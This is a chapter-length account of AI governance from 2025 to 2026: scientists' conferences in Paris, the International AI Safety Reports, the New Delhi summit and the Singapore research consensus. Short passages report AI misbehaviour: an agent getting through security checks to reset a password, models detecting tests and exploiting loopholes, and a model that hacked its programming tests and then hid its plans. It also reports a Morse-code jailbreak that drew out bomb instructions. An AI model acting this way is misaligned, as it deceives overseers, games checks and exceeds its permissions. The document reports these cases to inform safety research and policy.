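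He thought legal liability might achieve more in the meantime. If companies had to pay for the harm their AI does, they would need insurance, and insurers would insist on safety measures. American insurers did something similar in the early days of domestic electricity. After a series of fires and electrocutions, they set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify products. This approach works best for frequent, moderate harms, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that worries Russell most.

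### The second conference, after New Delhi

The association held its second conference at UNESCO House in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, starting four days after the New Delhi summit ended. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, and called the conference the most important AI governance meeting of the year. UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, co-hosted it. Nearly every country is a member of UNESCO, which made it a better venue than the OECD for an association that wanted global rules.

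In 2025 Russell compared humanity to passengers boarding an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever and has no safety standards. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports that in 2026 he asked the audience to imagine, "just hypothetically", that the world had set up tests for AGI and the systems had started failing them. He was describing the present, and was now also criticising governments for ignoring the results of tests they already had.

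The conference had also become more like an ordinary academic meeting. AAAI Press, the publisher of a leading association of AI researchers, published the accepted papers, each with up to ten pages of content. Because publications help their careers, young researchers have a reason to attend that is unrelated to the summits. The programme still covered a mix of subjects. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* (2026) describes a focus on global governance and safety standards, while Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* reports a session on human values with presentations on human rights and democracy. A full-day workshop addressed the question "Who Watches the Watchers?", according to Werner's *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26* (2026).

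The association met after the summit, too late to influence the New Delhi Declaration. This mattered little, since its 2025 call had also come too late. Losing visitors mattered more. In 2025 officials and journalists were already travelling to Paris, but in 2026 anyone who wanted to attend both events had to fly from India to France. The United States sent no meaningful delegation, according to The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, although American academics took part. The venue may have been part of the reason, since the US government had announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO.

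The later date had some advantages. Reporters could contrast the scientists' warnings with the optimism in New Delhi, as Forbes did, and the association did not have to compete with the summit for attention. Russell also used a session at the summit to promote the coming Paris conference as a chance to work together on AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

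The association has also sought influence that does not depend on a summit host. In January 2026 it was seeking accreditation with the UN and UNESCO, and liaison status with ISO, which would let it comment on international technical standards while committees are still drafting them. If the association holds its 2027 conference in February again, it will meet four months before the Geneva summit, early enough for a new list of demands to reach officials before they settle the text.

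## The official science conference of the Paris summit

The French government backed "AI, Science and Society", the conference that clashed with the association's meeting. It formed the summit's Science Days, and Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a group of engineering schools in Palaiseau, south of the city, hosted it. More than 3,800 people attended. The institute's president, Thierry Coulhon, said in News Tank's *IA : « Conséquences incroyables sur l'économie, la société, l'humanité »* (2025) that the Élysée and the summit's secretariat had suggested the event. Coulhon had been President Macron's research adviser at the Élysée until 2020. The suggestion suited IP Paris because it was already planning a launch for its AI research cluster, which had won €70 million of public money.

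At the opening of the conference, Coulhon told the scientists that they had a "responsibility to ensure that world leaders are equipped with the insights and questions" from their field, according to Dawn's *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025). In the interview, published the next morning, he said that the conference would keep to science and not encroach on the summit's geopolitical discussions. These two statements are compatible only if someone else took the conference's findings to the summit.

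### Intelligence as something people do together

Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and Inria, chaired the conference and gave the opening keynote. In his foreword to the programme, he wrote that intelligence is also "profoundly social" and arises from interactions among people, communities and institutions. A market, for example, can set a price that reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although none of them knows all of it. Most talk of AGI assumes a single machine that can do everything a clever person can and more, which Jordan thinks misdescribes human intelligence.

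He drew two conclusions, which HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?* reports at length. The first was that no single model could know enough to run people's lives, because what people want depends on their circumstances and on other people, and may change. The second was that AI should help groups work better. For this he wanted AI researchers to learn from economics, particularly the study of equilibria, which are situations where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

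Jordan also applied this to the law. IP Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) quotes him as saying that regulators should control systems of people and machines "at the level of their equilibria" and leave the underlying algorithms alone. If a navigation app sends every driver down the fastest street, each recommendation is correct when the app makes it, but the street soon jams. An inspector would have to watch the traffic to find the problem, because reading the code would reveal no mistake.

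The approach works well for harms that build up gradually, such as congestion or market power, because a regulator has time to notice them and adjust the rules. It is much less useful for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. One success would be enough, so somebody has to examine the model before release.

The social view of intelligence does not remove the fear of very capable machines either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is a standard source for that fear, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how people discuss AGI, points out that Bostrom already compared machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity". Jordan's argument sets a higher bar for AI than matching one person, but it does not show that AI will stay below that bar. *Unsocial Intelligence* is more favorable to Jordan's practical advice, since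 it asks whether testing AI in more social settings would lead to systems that do less unexpected harm.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said that AGI was close. Jordan, the conference's chairman, accused them of spreading "hype and hysteria", but he also said that AGI "will happen someday". IP Paris went further in its summary, reporting a consensus that AGI, as usually defined, might never arrive.

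### What the programme covered

The following breakdown of IP Paris's published programme counts each session once, under its main subject, and leaves out the general talks and debates.

| Subject | Sessions | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security of AI | 4 | A talk with a roundtable, two panels on thresholds, a roundtable on standards, and a session of talks by evaluators |
| Foundation models and generative AI | 3 | Two symposia and a roundtable |
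| Economics and work | 3 | Two plenary talks and a roundtable on software that manages employees |
| Sustainability | 2 | A symposium and a plenary talk |
| Mathematics of machine learning | 1 | Symposium |
| Health | 1 | Symposium |
| Fairness and privacy | 1 | Symposium |
| Other sciences and the humanities | 1 | Symposium |
| A scientific panel at the United Nations | 1 | Roundtable |

Safety had four sessions, more than any other topic, which is surprising for a summit that critics accuse of ignoring it. However, all four were on the second day, and only Yoshua Bengio's presentation of the International AI Safety Report was in the main amphitheatre. The panels on thresholds were at the same time as the symposia on health and sustainability. The evaluators spoke at the same time as Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France, two of the best-known economists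 at the conference.

Companies played a large part, with speakers from Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM. None of the five speakers in the symposium on foundation models gave a university or public research body as their main employer, while all five in the mathematics symposium did. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies Jordan attacked, had no speakers on the programme who could reply.

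Three French ministers attended. In *Discours de Philippe Baptiste à l'occasion des Science Days*, the research minister, Baptiste (2025), said it was "no coincidence" that scientists were opening the summit, because research was at the core of AI. He named reliability and cybersecurity among the problems that needed more work. He then urged the researchers to "come here, stay here". He advertised a new AI campus that France would build with the United Arab Emirates, with more than €30 billion in funding, and announced that École Polytechnique would soon sign a partnership with an AI university in Abu Dhabi. That university's president, Eric Xing, had given one of the first talks the day before. Baptiste did not mention thresholds or Bengio's report.

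### The case against early regulation

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most outspoken sceptic. Knott, who attended, noted that LeCun called AI regulation "medieval" and said that Europe "has nothing to offer" cutting-edge AI research, an awkward message for an event the French government was using to attract researchers. By "medieval" he probably meant rules on who may have the technology, since he has elsewhere compared such rules to limits on the printing press. He told the conference that a few companies on the American West Coast or in China should not control culture and knowledge, a principle that also suited Meta's business. He feared that rivalry between governments would lead them to ban the release of open models.

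LeCun's technical argument also affects the case for regulation, because strict rules on language models make less sense if these models can never become very dangerous. He said that nobody would reach human-level intelligence by training AI on text alone, and warned of "exponential divergence" when a model writes one word after another. In its usual form, the argument assumes that each word has a small probability *e* of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model cannot recover from them. The probability that an answer of *n* words stays correct is then

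(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an answer with no errors is about 37% for 100 words and less than 1% for 500. This calculation assumes that the model cannot recover from an error, but newer models check their work and correct it. LeCun advised young researchers who wanted to build human-level AI not to work on language models, though many who ignored him have done well.

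His other argument was about the quantity of data. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and he estimated that each fibre carries roughly one byte a second. Over four years of waking hours, this adds up to about 100 trillion bytes, which he said was more than the largest language models had been trained on. The comparison treats every byte as equally useful, although much of what a child sees is the same from one second to the next. It is a good reason to train AI on video as well as text, but weak evidence about how dangerous a model trained mainly on text could become.

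LeCun and Jordan discussed regulation again in an evening debate with three other scientists. The fullest account, by Alfonso Mateos Vicente, a master's student at École Polytechnique, appears in 科技世代千高原's *人工智能行动峰会巴黎理工分会场*. According to Mateos Vicente, Jordan thought regulation should wait until a technology had matured, because acting early only makes things harder. LeCun opposed heavy rules that could stifle open-source work, and was not worried about a flood of AI-generated information, since people choose what they read.

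The others disagreed. Stéphane Mallat of the Collège de France thought that regulation was inevitable and that, without it, a few monopolies would make the important decisions. Asuman Özdağlar of MIT wanted rules that would make AI easier to understand, because a doctor cannot use a prediction without knowing the reasons for it. Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute preferred rules written by people with technical knowledge. He also worried about the energy that reasoning models use. LeCun thought this concern was often exaggerated, since engineers were constantly improving efficiency.

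Knott's impression that the conference leaned against regulation therefore fits the two best-known speakers on the first day, but fits the rest less well. On the second day, the Harvard political theorist Danielle Allen argued against waiting for things to go wrong, and Aghion called for an active competition policy because so few companies controlled cloud computing and AI chips. Bengio told the same roundtable that it was wishful thinking to treat autonomous agents as mere tools. According to Mateos Vicente, Ece Kamar of Microsoft had already given the example of an AI agent that, while doing an ordinary task, got through online security checks to reset a password, although nobody had designed it to do so.

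### Thresholds, three days before the deadline

Before the Paris summit, CFG's *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris* reminded governments of the AI Seoul Summit's plan for risk thresholds and asked them to take the first steps together. Instead, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute organised a two-hour session at the Science Days on the morning of 7 February. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) refers directly to the Seoul plan. Agnès Delaborde, who helped introduce the session, chaired the summit's working group on safety, so the discussion had at least one official route to the summit's organisers.

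Karine Perset of the OECD presented a survey of experts, whose full results came out six months later. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part, and asked how far they agreed with 98 statements. They distinguished several ways of setting a limit:

- By harm, as a combination of how likely it is and how severe it would be.
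- By capability, together with the safeguards that a model with that capability would need.
- By red lines, meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- By the amount of computing used in training.

Computing is the easiest to measure, but the experts widely agreed that nobody should use it alone to decide whether a system is too dangerous, because it is a poor guide to risk. They also agreed that companies should tell the public when a model crosses a threshold, and that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves. In Seoul, companies had kept the right to set their own. The experts were divided on how to justify a particular threshold and how many to have, questions a minister would need answered. The survey never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues admit it may have implied they were.

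The panels compared AI with older industries. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of American aviation rules, under which the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work towards such a number from the parts. If an aircraft has three independent backup systems and each fails once in a thousand hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

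1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody can do this calculation for a frontier AI model. There is little data on past accidents, the models keep changing, and people use them for too many purposes to list. Copies of one model also share the same flaws, so a second copy may not help much as a backup. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. That is a good reason to start the discussion, but the data needed for the calculation is still missing.

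Most companies had therefore chosen capability thresholds, which they can check with tests. But somebody still has to work out how much harm a given capability would cause, and the panels found no agreed method. Participants warned that the focus of company frameworks on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomy might be groupthink. They also pointed out that a precise probability can hide a value judgement about how much safety is enough.

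The session ended without a proposed threshold. This was an honest reflection of the science, but it was far from what the ministers had hoped for. The organisers listed open questions about measurement, coordination and what to do when a model crosses a limit, and gave an email address for anyone working on them.

### Evaluators and the UN roundtable

In the afternoon, five organisations that evaluate AI systems or oversee their security shared a ninety-minute session. PRISM Eval, Apollo Research and METR test models, while the European AI Office and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI are public bodies. The mix was sensible because the testers know how models behave and the officials have some power to act on what they find. The panels on thresholds had shown how much depends on tests, so this session would have been useful to ministers, but it took place on a Friday outside Paris, three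 days before the leaders met.

The UN roundtable had one hour that morning. Governments had agreed in 2024 to create an international scientific panel on AI, and Spain and Costa Rica were leading the talks on its design. Participants discussed what the OECD's AI partnership, the G20 and the network of AI safety institutes could contribute. The leaders' statement supported the UN panel, so this session matched the summit's text more closely than any other at the Science Days. But the draft of 30 January, a week before the roundtable, already included that commitment.

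### What official status brought

Participants did not agree on how the conference related to the summit. Baptiste said it opened the summit. ELLIS (2025), a network of European AI researchers, called it a "crucial prelude", and the OECD described it as a "satellite event". The timetable fits the OECD's description best, because EU member states had finished approving the leaders' statement by the first evening, before any of the safety sessions.

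IP Paris wrote that the conference had "set the stage" for the discussions in the Grand Palais and would influence public policy, but it did not name any conclusions that were passed to the leaders. The association had at least told governments what its members wanted in its call to action, although that came a day late. Knott asked how the content of the side events could "work its way into the agreements signed by the leaders". He thought that future summits should make safety reports a central subject, and that politicians should make decisions detailed enough to put real, auditable limits on large companies' AI systems.

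I think the separation was mostly deliberate. Coulhon had said the scientists would keep out of the summit's politics, which made it easier to bring LeCun, Bengio and three ministers to the same campus. It also meant nobody had to turn their disagreements into advice. Sustainability was a partial exception, because the host wanted results on it. The Sustainable AI Coalition, which launched at the summit, advertised the conference's symposium in *AI Action Summit Conference*, and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face presented a project there that compares how much energy different AI models use.

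Scientists also had other ways to speak to politicians. Macron received a group of scientists and Nobel laureates at the Élysée on 4 February, according to Gulf Today's *France pitches AI summit as wake-up call for Europe* (2025), two days before the conference began. University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* describes a safety researcher joining a panel on trust, governance and industry commitments in the Grand Palais. Both events required a personal invitation. The Science Days gave thousands of researchers an official badge and gave the French state an audience for its investments.

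On 9 February 2026, a week before the New Delhi summit, the host institutions repeated the format on a smaller scale with an afternoon of talks at the Collège de France. IP Paris' *AI in Paris* (2026) lists Baptiste, Bouverot and Chappaz on the programme. This time the researchers were speaking to French politicians about a summit run by India. They wanted better proof that AI systems are reliable and clearer limits on where to use them, according to HEC Paris' *India Summit Asks If AI Can Scale Without Breaking Trust* (2026).

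## The second report and scientists at the New Delhi summit

OpenAI's o3 had made the first full International AI Safety Report out of date before publication, and Yoshua Bengio stopped relying on one publication a year. His team issued two short updates in October and November 2025, then the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on 3 February, thirteen days before the New Delhi summit opened. India treated the second edition much as France had treated the first. A minister wrote a foreword, the report had an hour at the summit, and governments left it out of their declaration. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk" (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

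### Two updates between editions

The UK government published the first update in October 2025. In his foreword, Bengio wrote that significant changes in AI could happen within months, "sometimes weeks". The update covered the abilities AI systems had gained since January. New training methods allowed them to reason step by step and to work alone for longer. These advances also created new difficulties in biology, cyber security and overseeing the systems themselves.

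The second update, in November, covered efforts to reduce the risks. Developers had better ways to train safer models and monitor their answers, but Bengio warned in the UK government's publication that the amount of harm these measures prevented was often uncertain. The number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. So the published frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were still spreading, even though the Paris summit had not followed up on them.

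Both updates came out about three months or more before the New Delhi summit, when officials could presumably still change the declaration. Most of the scientists' earlier papers and appeals had come too late for that. The declaration includes nothing from the updates, so lateness cannot fully explain why governments ignored the scientists' work.

### What the experts found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that leading AI systems had answered International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal standard in 2025. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. At least 700 million people used leading systems every week. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

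The second report also contained more evidence of harm. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-associated groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The experts saw no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

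The second International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This weakens the safety frameworks that twelve companies published or updated in 2025, because those frameworks depend on such tests.

The experts thought existing systems still lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. The break-in at Hugging Face five months later demonstrated those skills.

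### A narrower report for a broader summit

Bengio made the second edition narrower than the first. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries on the advisory panel | 30 | 29 |
| Companies thanked for reviewing it | 14, without OpenAI | 18, including OpenAI |
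| Bias, environment, privacy and copyright | Included | Left out |
| Chapters on systemic risks | Several, including jobs, the environment, market concentration and the "AI divide" | Jobs and human autonomy |
| Future progress | Described in general terms, with disagreements | Four scenarios from the OECD, plus forecasts |

Bengio said the report was narrowed because careful analysis is most useful where the evidence is thinnest, and because a narrower report would not duplicate the work of the UN's new scientific panel. Both reasons are sensible, but the timing was unfortunate because India had built its summit around much broader subjects. The 2025 edition, which had chapters on the environment and on the gap between rich and poor countries, would have suited New Delhi better than the edition written for it.

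The scenarios and forecasts were more specific than the interim report's accounts of disagreement. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to faster progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped produce the forecasts. If progress continued at its current pace until 2030, experts expected AI to complete well-defined programming tasks that take engineers several days. This already looks cautious, because by late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

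### The United States leaves the list

In July 2025 the UK government's list of the advisory panel still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, all of the earlier thirty except the United States. The change is easy to overlook because the edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

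Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign the final report, though he said American officials had commented on earlier versions. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, and it is not publicly known whether the government objected to any of the findings.

The United States more likely objected to the international process. The report recommends no policies, so it gave governments little to reject, and Washington was leaving or opposing many international bodies. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had opposed letting international bodies create frameworks for governing AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Nine days after the report came out, the United States objected strongly when the UN General Assembly approved the UN's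 scientific panel on AI, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The refusal did little damage to the report's content. Stuart Russell, Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan were still among the senior advisers, and the largest American developers reviewed drafts. But without a panel member, the report lost its official advocate in the US government, which has the most power over those developers.

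### The official research symposium

India held its own scientific event, the Research Symposium on AI and its Impact, at the summit venue on 18 February, the day before the leaders spoke. The IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, organised the symposium. The International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad was its "knowledge partner", according to Embassy of India, Manila's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. IndiaAI Mission's *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact (RSAI 2026)* describes the aim as turning new research into "actionable, real-world outcomes".

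The summit's research symposium received more than 250 submissions, according to Digital India's *Research Symposium at India AI Impact Summit Draws the World’s AI Minds*. The programme had keynotes, panels and 60 posters. Half the posters were in a Global South showcase, and the rest were in Indian and student showcases. NDTV said the Global South showcase would present solutions to problems that AI research often neglects.

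Safety had a modest place in the research symposium. Construction World's *Research Symposium at India AI Impact Summit Draws Global Minds* lists "safety and trust" as one of about seven subjects, which closely follow the summit's pillars. If each had received an equal share, safety would have taken up about a seventh of the programme, compared with four of the seventeen sessions at the Science Days in Paris. Dataquest's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* also quotes one speaker who, in general remarks, called for international cooperation to manage AI's dangers.

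Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission, promised in IANS's *India to host global research symposium on AI and its impact* that the symposium would be "a bridge between research, policy, and practice". It could not affect the declaration, because officials had almost finished the text eight days earlier. Any influence on policy would have to come later, through the Indian ministry that ran the symposium.

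### An hour for the report

Bengio's team presented the report on the morning of 20 February, the day after the leaders' speeches. The panel included Nelson, Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo, and Adam Beaumont, director of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

When the moderator asked what had changed most since 2025, Bengio named AI agents. Someone who uses a chatbot sees each answer and decides what to do with it. An agent may work for hours or days with the user's passwords and internet access, so people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Agents had also begun to interact with each other, and Bengio found the early signs "a bit concerning".

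Teo warned that a badly aimed rule gives citizens "a false promise" of protection. As an example of a targeted rule, she cited a new Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified of them. The services had long argued that they were not responsible for making such images. Beaumont wanted many independent evaluators to check AI models, much as auditors check company accounts.

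### Russell's session on coordination

Russell's session began at five o'clock that afternoon. AI Safety Connect, which holds meetings at the AI summits and the UN General Assembly, ran it with his association and an Indian non-profit, the Digital Empowerment Foundation. Earlier in the week AI Safety Connect had held a full day of panels and demonstrations, with a speech by the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof.

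Russell divided AI safety into two problems. Engineers have to work out how to build safe systems, and governments have to ensure that "only those systems get built". He said the second problem needs international coordination because harms such as psychological damage to children and the loss of human control cross borders.

Digital Watch's transcript shows how the other speakers approached the second problem:

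- Mathias Cormann of the OECD said that "occasionally we should slow down" to test and audit AI. His priority was reporting accidents and near misses. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had already described how they manage risks under the G7's Hiroshima code. He thought this work could lead to an international centre that passes warnings between governments and developers, without punishing companies that report in good faith.
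- Teo used the example of an Airbus A380, which disturbs the air so much that the next plane has to wait. Officials need research, tests and simulations to choose a safe distance, including in tropical storms. Countries then need compatible rules, because airlines fly between them.
- Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said that rules are only "strong on paper" without an agency to enforce them.
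- Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, blamed the race between leading developers and called for a slowdown. He thought investors had lost most of their influence over these companies.

Teo's comparison also explains why governments found it hard to act on Bengio's report. The report summarises the research, but someone still has to run the tests that turn it into a standard, and the report's experts had found that AI tests were becoming less reliable.

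The panel had no official from the United States or China and nobody from a leading AI developer. Its moderator, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe, argued that other countries could still shape AI by pooling their money and market power. That approach could work for incident reports, or for tests of products that companies want to sell in those countries. It is much less likely to produce the slowdown Tallinn wanted, because the race is mainly between American and Chinese companies.

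At the session, Teo promised to update Singapore's list of priorities for AI safety research within a year, and the new list came out later in 2026.

### Researchers with other priorities

Some researchers thought this discussion defined safety too narrowly. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, held a session on the subject the same day. Its co-host Virginia Dignum argued that AI often does harm because of the institutions and economic interests around it, even when the model has no technical flaw. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) gives the speakers' reasons.

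Lourino Chemane, who leads work on Mozambique's national AI strategy, wanted safety to mean "the protection of people, not only systems". He said women, children and young people were the first victims when someone misused AI. His government was therefore asking lawyers, social scientists and teachers for advice, as well as engineers. It had also adopted rules for data centres and cloud computing, because it saw control of this infrastructure as part of national sovereignty.

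Jibu Elias, an Indian researcher and activist, said AI excluded India's tribal populations because major systems did not cover their languages. He also accused data centre developers of manipulating local communities and using up groundwater where water was already scarce. Neha Kumar of Georgia Tech asked who makes decisions about AI and who benefits from them.

Bengio's report supports part of this criticism. The experts found that AI performs worse in languages that are rare in its training data. But they had just removed the environmental subjects, including the effects of data centres on water and energy, so an Indian official looking for evidence on Elias's complaint would have had to consult the 2025 edition.

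Other speakers at the session disagreed about the remedy. Yannis Ioannidis, the association's president, saw no social problem in the safety of the technology itself and wanted to regulate only the data that goes into it and how people use it. That approach would not cover a model that deceives its testers before anyone has put it to use. Sara Hooker, who co-founded the AI company Adaption Labs, suggested that developers state which languages they have tested a model in and what they have not tested, instead of calling it safe for everyone.

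India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tried to combine the two views in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He praised if-then commitments and tests for dangerous abilities, but wrote that safety in the Global South also depended on inclusion, capable institutions and fair access to computing.

I think he was right to combine them, because poor countries are exposed to frontier risks too. A country with few AI users can still suffer an AI-assisted attack on its banks or hospitals. Chemane said Mozambique already had cybersecurity problems linked to AI. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank told Russell's session that countries with little expertise cannot predict new kinds of attack, so they need to learn from the companies that test their own defences.

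The British computer scientist Wendy Hall found the summit too big, with "not enough actual real debate about the core", and noted that nearly all the leaders and company heads who had spoken the day before were men. In her view, a decision about AI cannot be ethical if such a narrow group makes it.

### What the declaration says about science

The declaration's "Science" section is about using AI for research in other fields. Governments wanted to give more countries access to research infrastructure and took note of a voluntary network of institutions that use AI in science. They did not mention the International AI Safety Report or any other scientific assessment of AI.

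They came closest to the report's subject in a paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI". They wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and supported technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in their text. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and tests. They did not name any specific danger, although Vaishnaw had described several of the report's proposed safeguards in his foreword.

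The draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February differs from the final text only in small corrections and blanks for the countries' names, so officials had settled nearly every word within a week of the report's publication. The timing does not excuse the omission, because India had a professor on the advisory panel and Vaishnaw must have known about the report before it came out.

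The declaration's mild wording made it easy to support. The AI Impact Summit's list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The United States and Britain endorsed the declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement. Britain had complained that the Paris text did not deal properly with national security, but the New Delhi text has only one short paragraph on security and does not mention national security.

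The United States endorsed the declaration in the same month it withheld support from the report. The declaration imposed no requirements on American companies and endorsed voluntary, industry-led measures, which suited American policy. The United States might not have signed if the declaration had included a sentence welcoming Bengio's report, but there is no evidence that anyone proposed one.

### The report's future and the Geneva summit

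Bengio told the audience in New Delhi that he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting". Neither he nor the British government appears to have announced a third edition. He is also working with the UN panel, which published a preliminary report in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Bengio and Nelson also discussed adding policy options to the report. Scientists would describe several actions a government could take and the likely results of each, without recommending any. This would help ministers who accept the evidence but do not know how to respond. It would also make the report harder to keep neutral, because the writers would have to choose which options to include, and a government could object if the list included a ban or a licence.

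Swiss officials have shown some interest in the scientists' work. A Swiss speaker named the International AI Safety Report as an example of shared evidence in a speech given while Switzerland was still offering to host a summit, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Welcome address*. In July 2026 the minister Albert Rösti said Switzerland wanted to connect rule-making more closely with science and technology, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications expects the summit's Delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, to help shape its scientific profile.

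In August 2026, ten months before the Geneva summit, the Swiss government chose prosperity through AI and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI as the summit's two priorities. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs. In it, the Council promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda, but does not mention Bengio's report.

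The preparations already include several research events, none of them mainly about extreme risks. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* describes a conference on how countries can depend less on American and Chinese AI, which a centre at the Swiss university EPFL planned for 10 November 2026. The summit will take place alongside the UN's AI for Good meeting and PAIRS, a symposium on public participation in AI, according to the Social Science Research Council's events calendar.

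People consulted in April also stressed Switzerland's universities, its national supercomputer and Apertus, an open Swiss language model. In ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), the organisers hoped the preparations would help Swiss inventions find investors. France had a similar national aim at the Science Days.

Bengio published the last two editions in late January and early February. If a third comes out at the same time of year, Swiss officials will have more than four months to use it before the summit, compared with less than two weeks for the hosts in Paris and New Delhi.

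## Scientific meetings and appeals outside the summits since 2025

Ten weeks after the Paris summit, more than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on which AI safety problems most needed research. In September 2025, another group of scientists, joined by former heads of state, used the opening of the UN General Assembly to demand international "red lines" for AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed its own scientific panel on AI. No summit host set the agenda for these efforts, so they are a rough test of how much the hosts had been holding the scientists back.

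### What the scientists agreed on in Singapore

Max Tegmark planned the Singapore meeting of 26 April 2025 with seven other scholars, including Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue, who had all worked on the consensus paper on extreme risks. He told AFP that the mood in Singapore was "exactly the opposite of Paris" (The Star, *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*).

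*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), published on 8 May, reports that participants came from 11 countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent researchers, as did Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Britain, Japan and South Korea sent staff from their AI safety institutes. But the list of contributors includes no official from the US federal government and nobody from a large Chinese developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. Tegmark's statement to AFP that "the Americans and the Chinese agree" could therefore only apply to the researchers.

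The planning committee compiled a draft from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's institute. It sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of comments. The committee wanted to keep whatever a diverse group broadly agreed on, a looser test than the unanimity behind the consensus paper.

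The group sorted the research problems into three areas:

1. Risk assessment covers what a system can do and how much harm could follow. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without AI. Existing tests miss a lot. One system gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release.
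2. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. One model wrote "let's hack" and passed its programming tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.
3. Control covers how to monitor a system in use and intervene when it misbehaves. In 2025 this area also included research on helping society adapt to AI.

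Song and colleagues left out policy, although they wrote that technical solutions alone would not be enough. Leaving policy out made agreement much easier, because nobody had to say what a government should do about a model that fails a test.

They also explained why rivals might cooperate. They called some research an "area of mutual interest", meaning that a developer gains by sharing it even with competitors. An AI accident or attack anywhere can hurt every company and country, and some safety research gives little commercial advantage to whoever does it. Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but work together on safety information and standards. Candidates for sharing in AI include risk thresholds, ways to verify a system's behaviour, and warnings that a new model could help criminals worldwide. The group recognised that a method for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities could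 be too sensitive to share.

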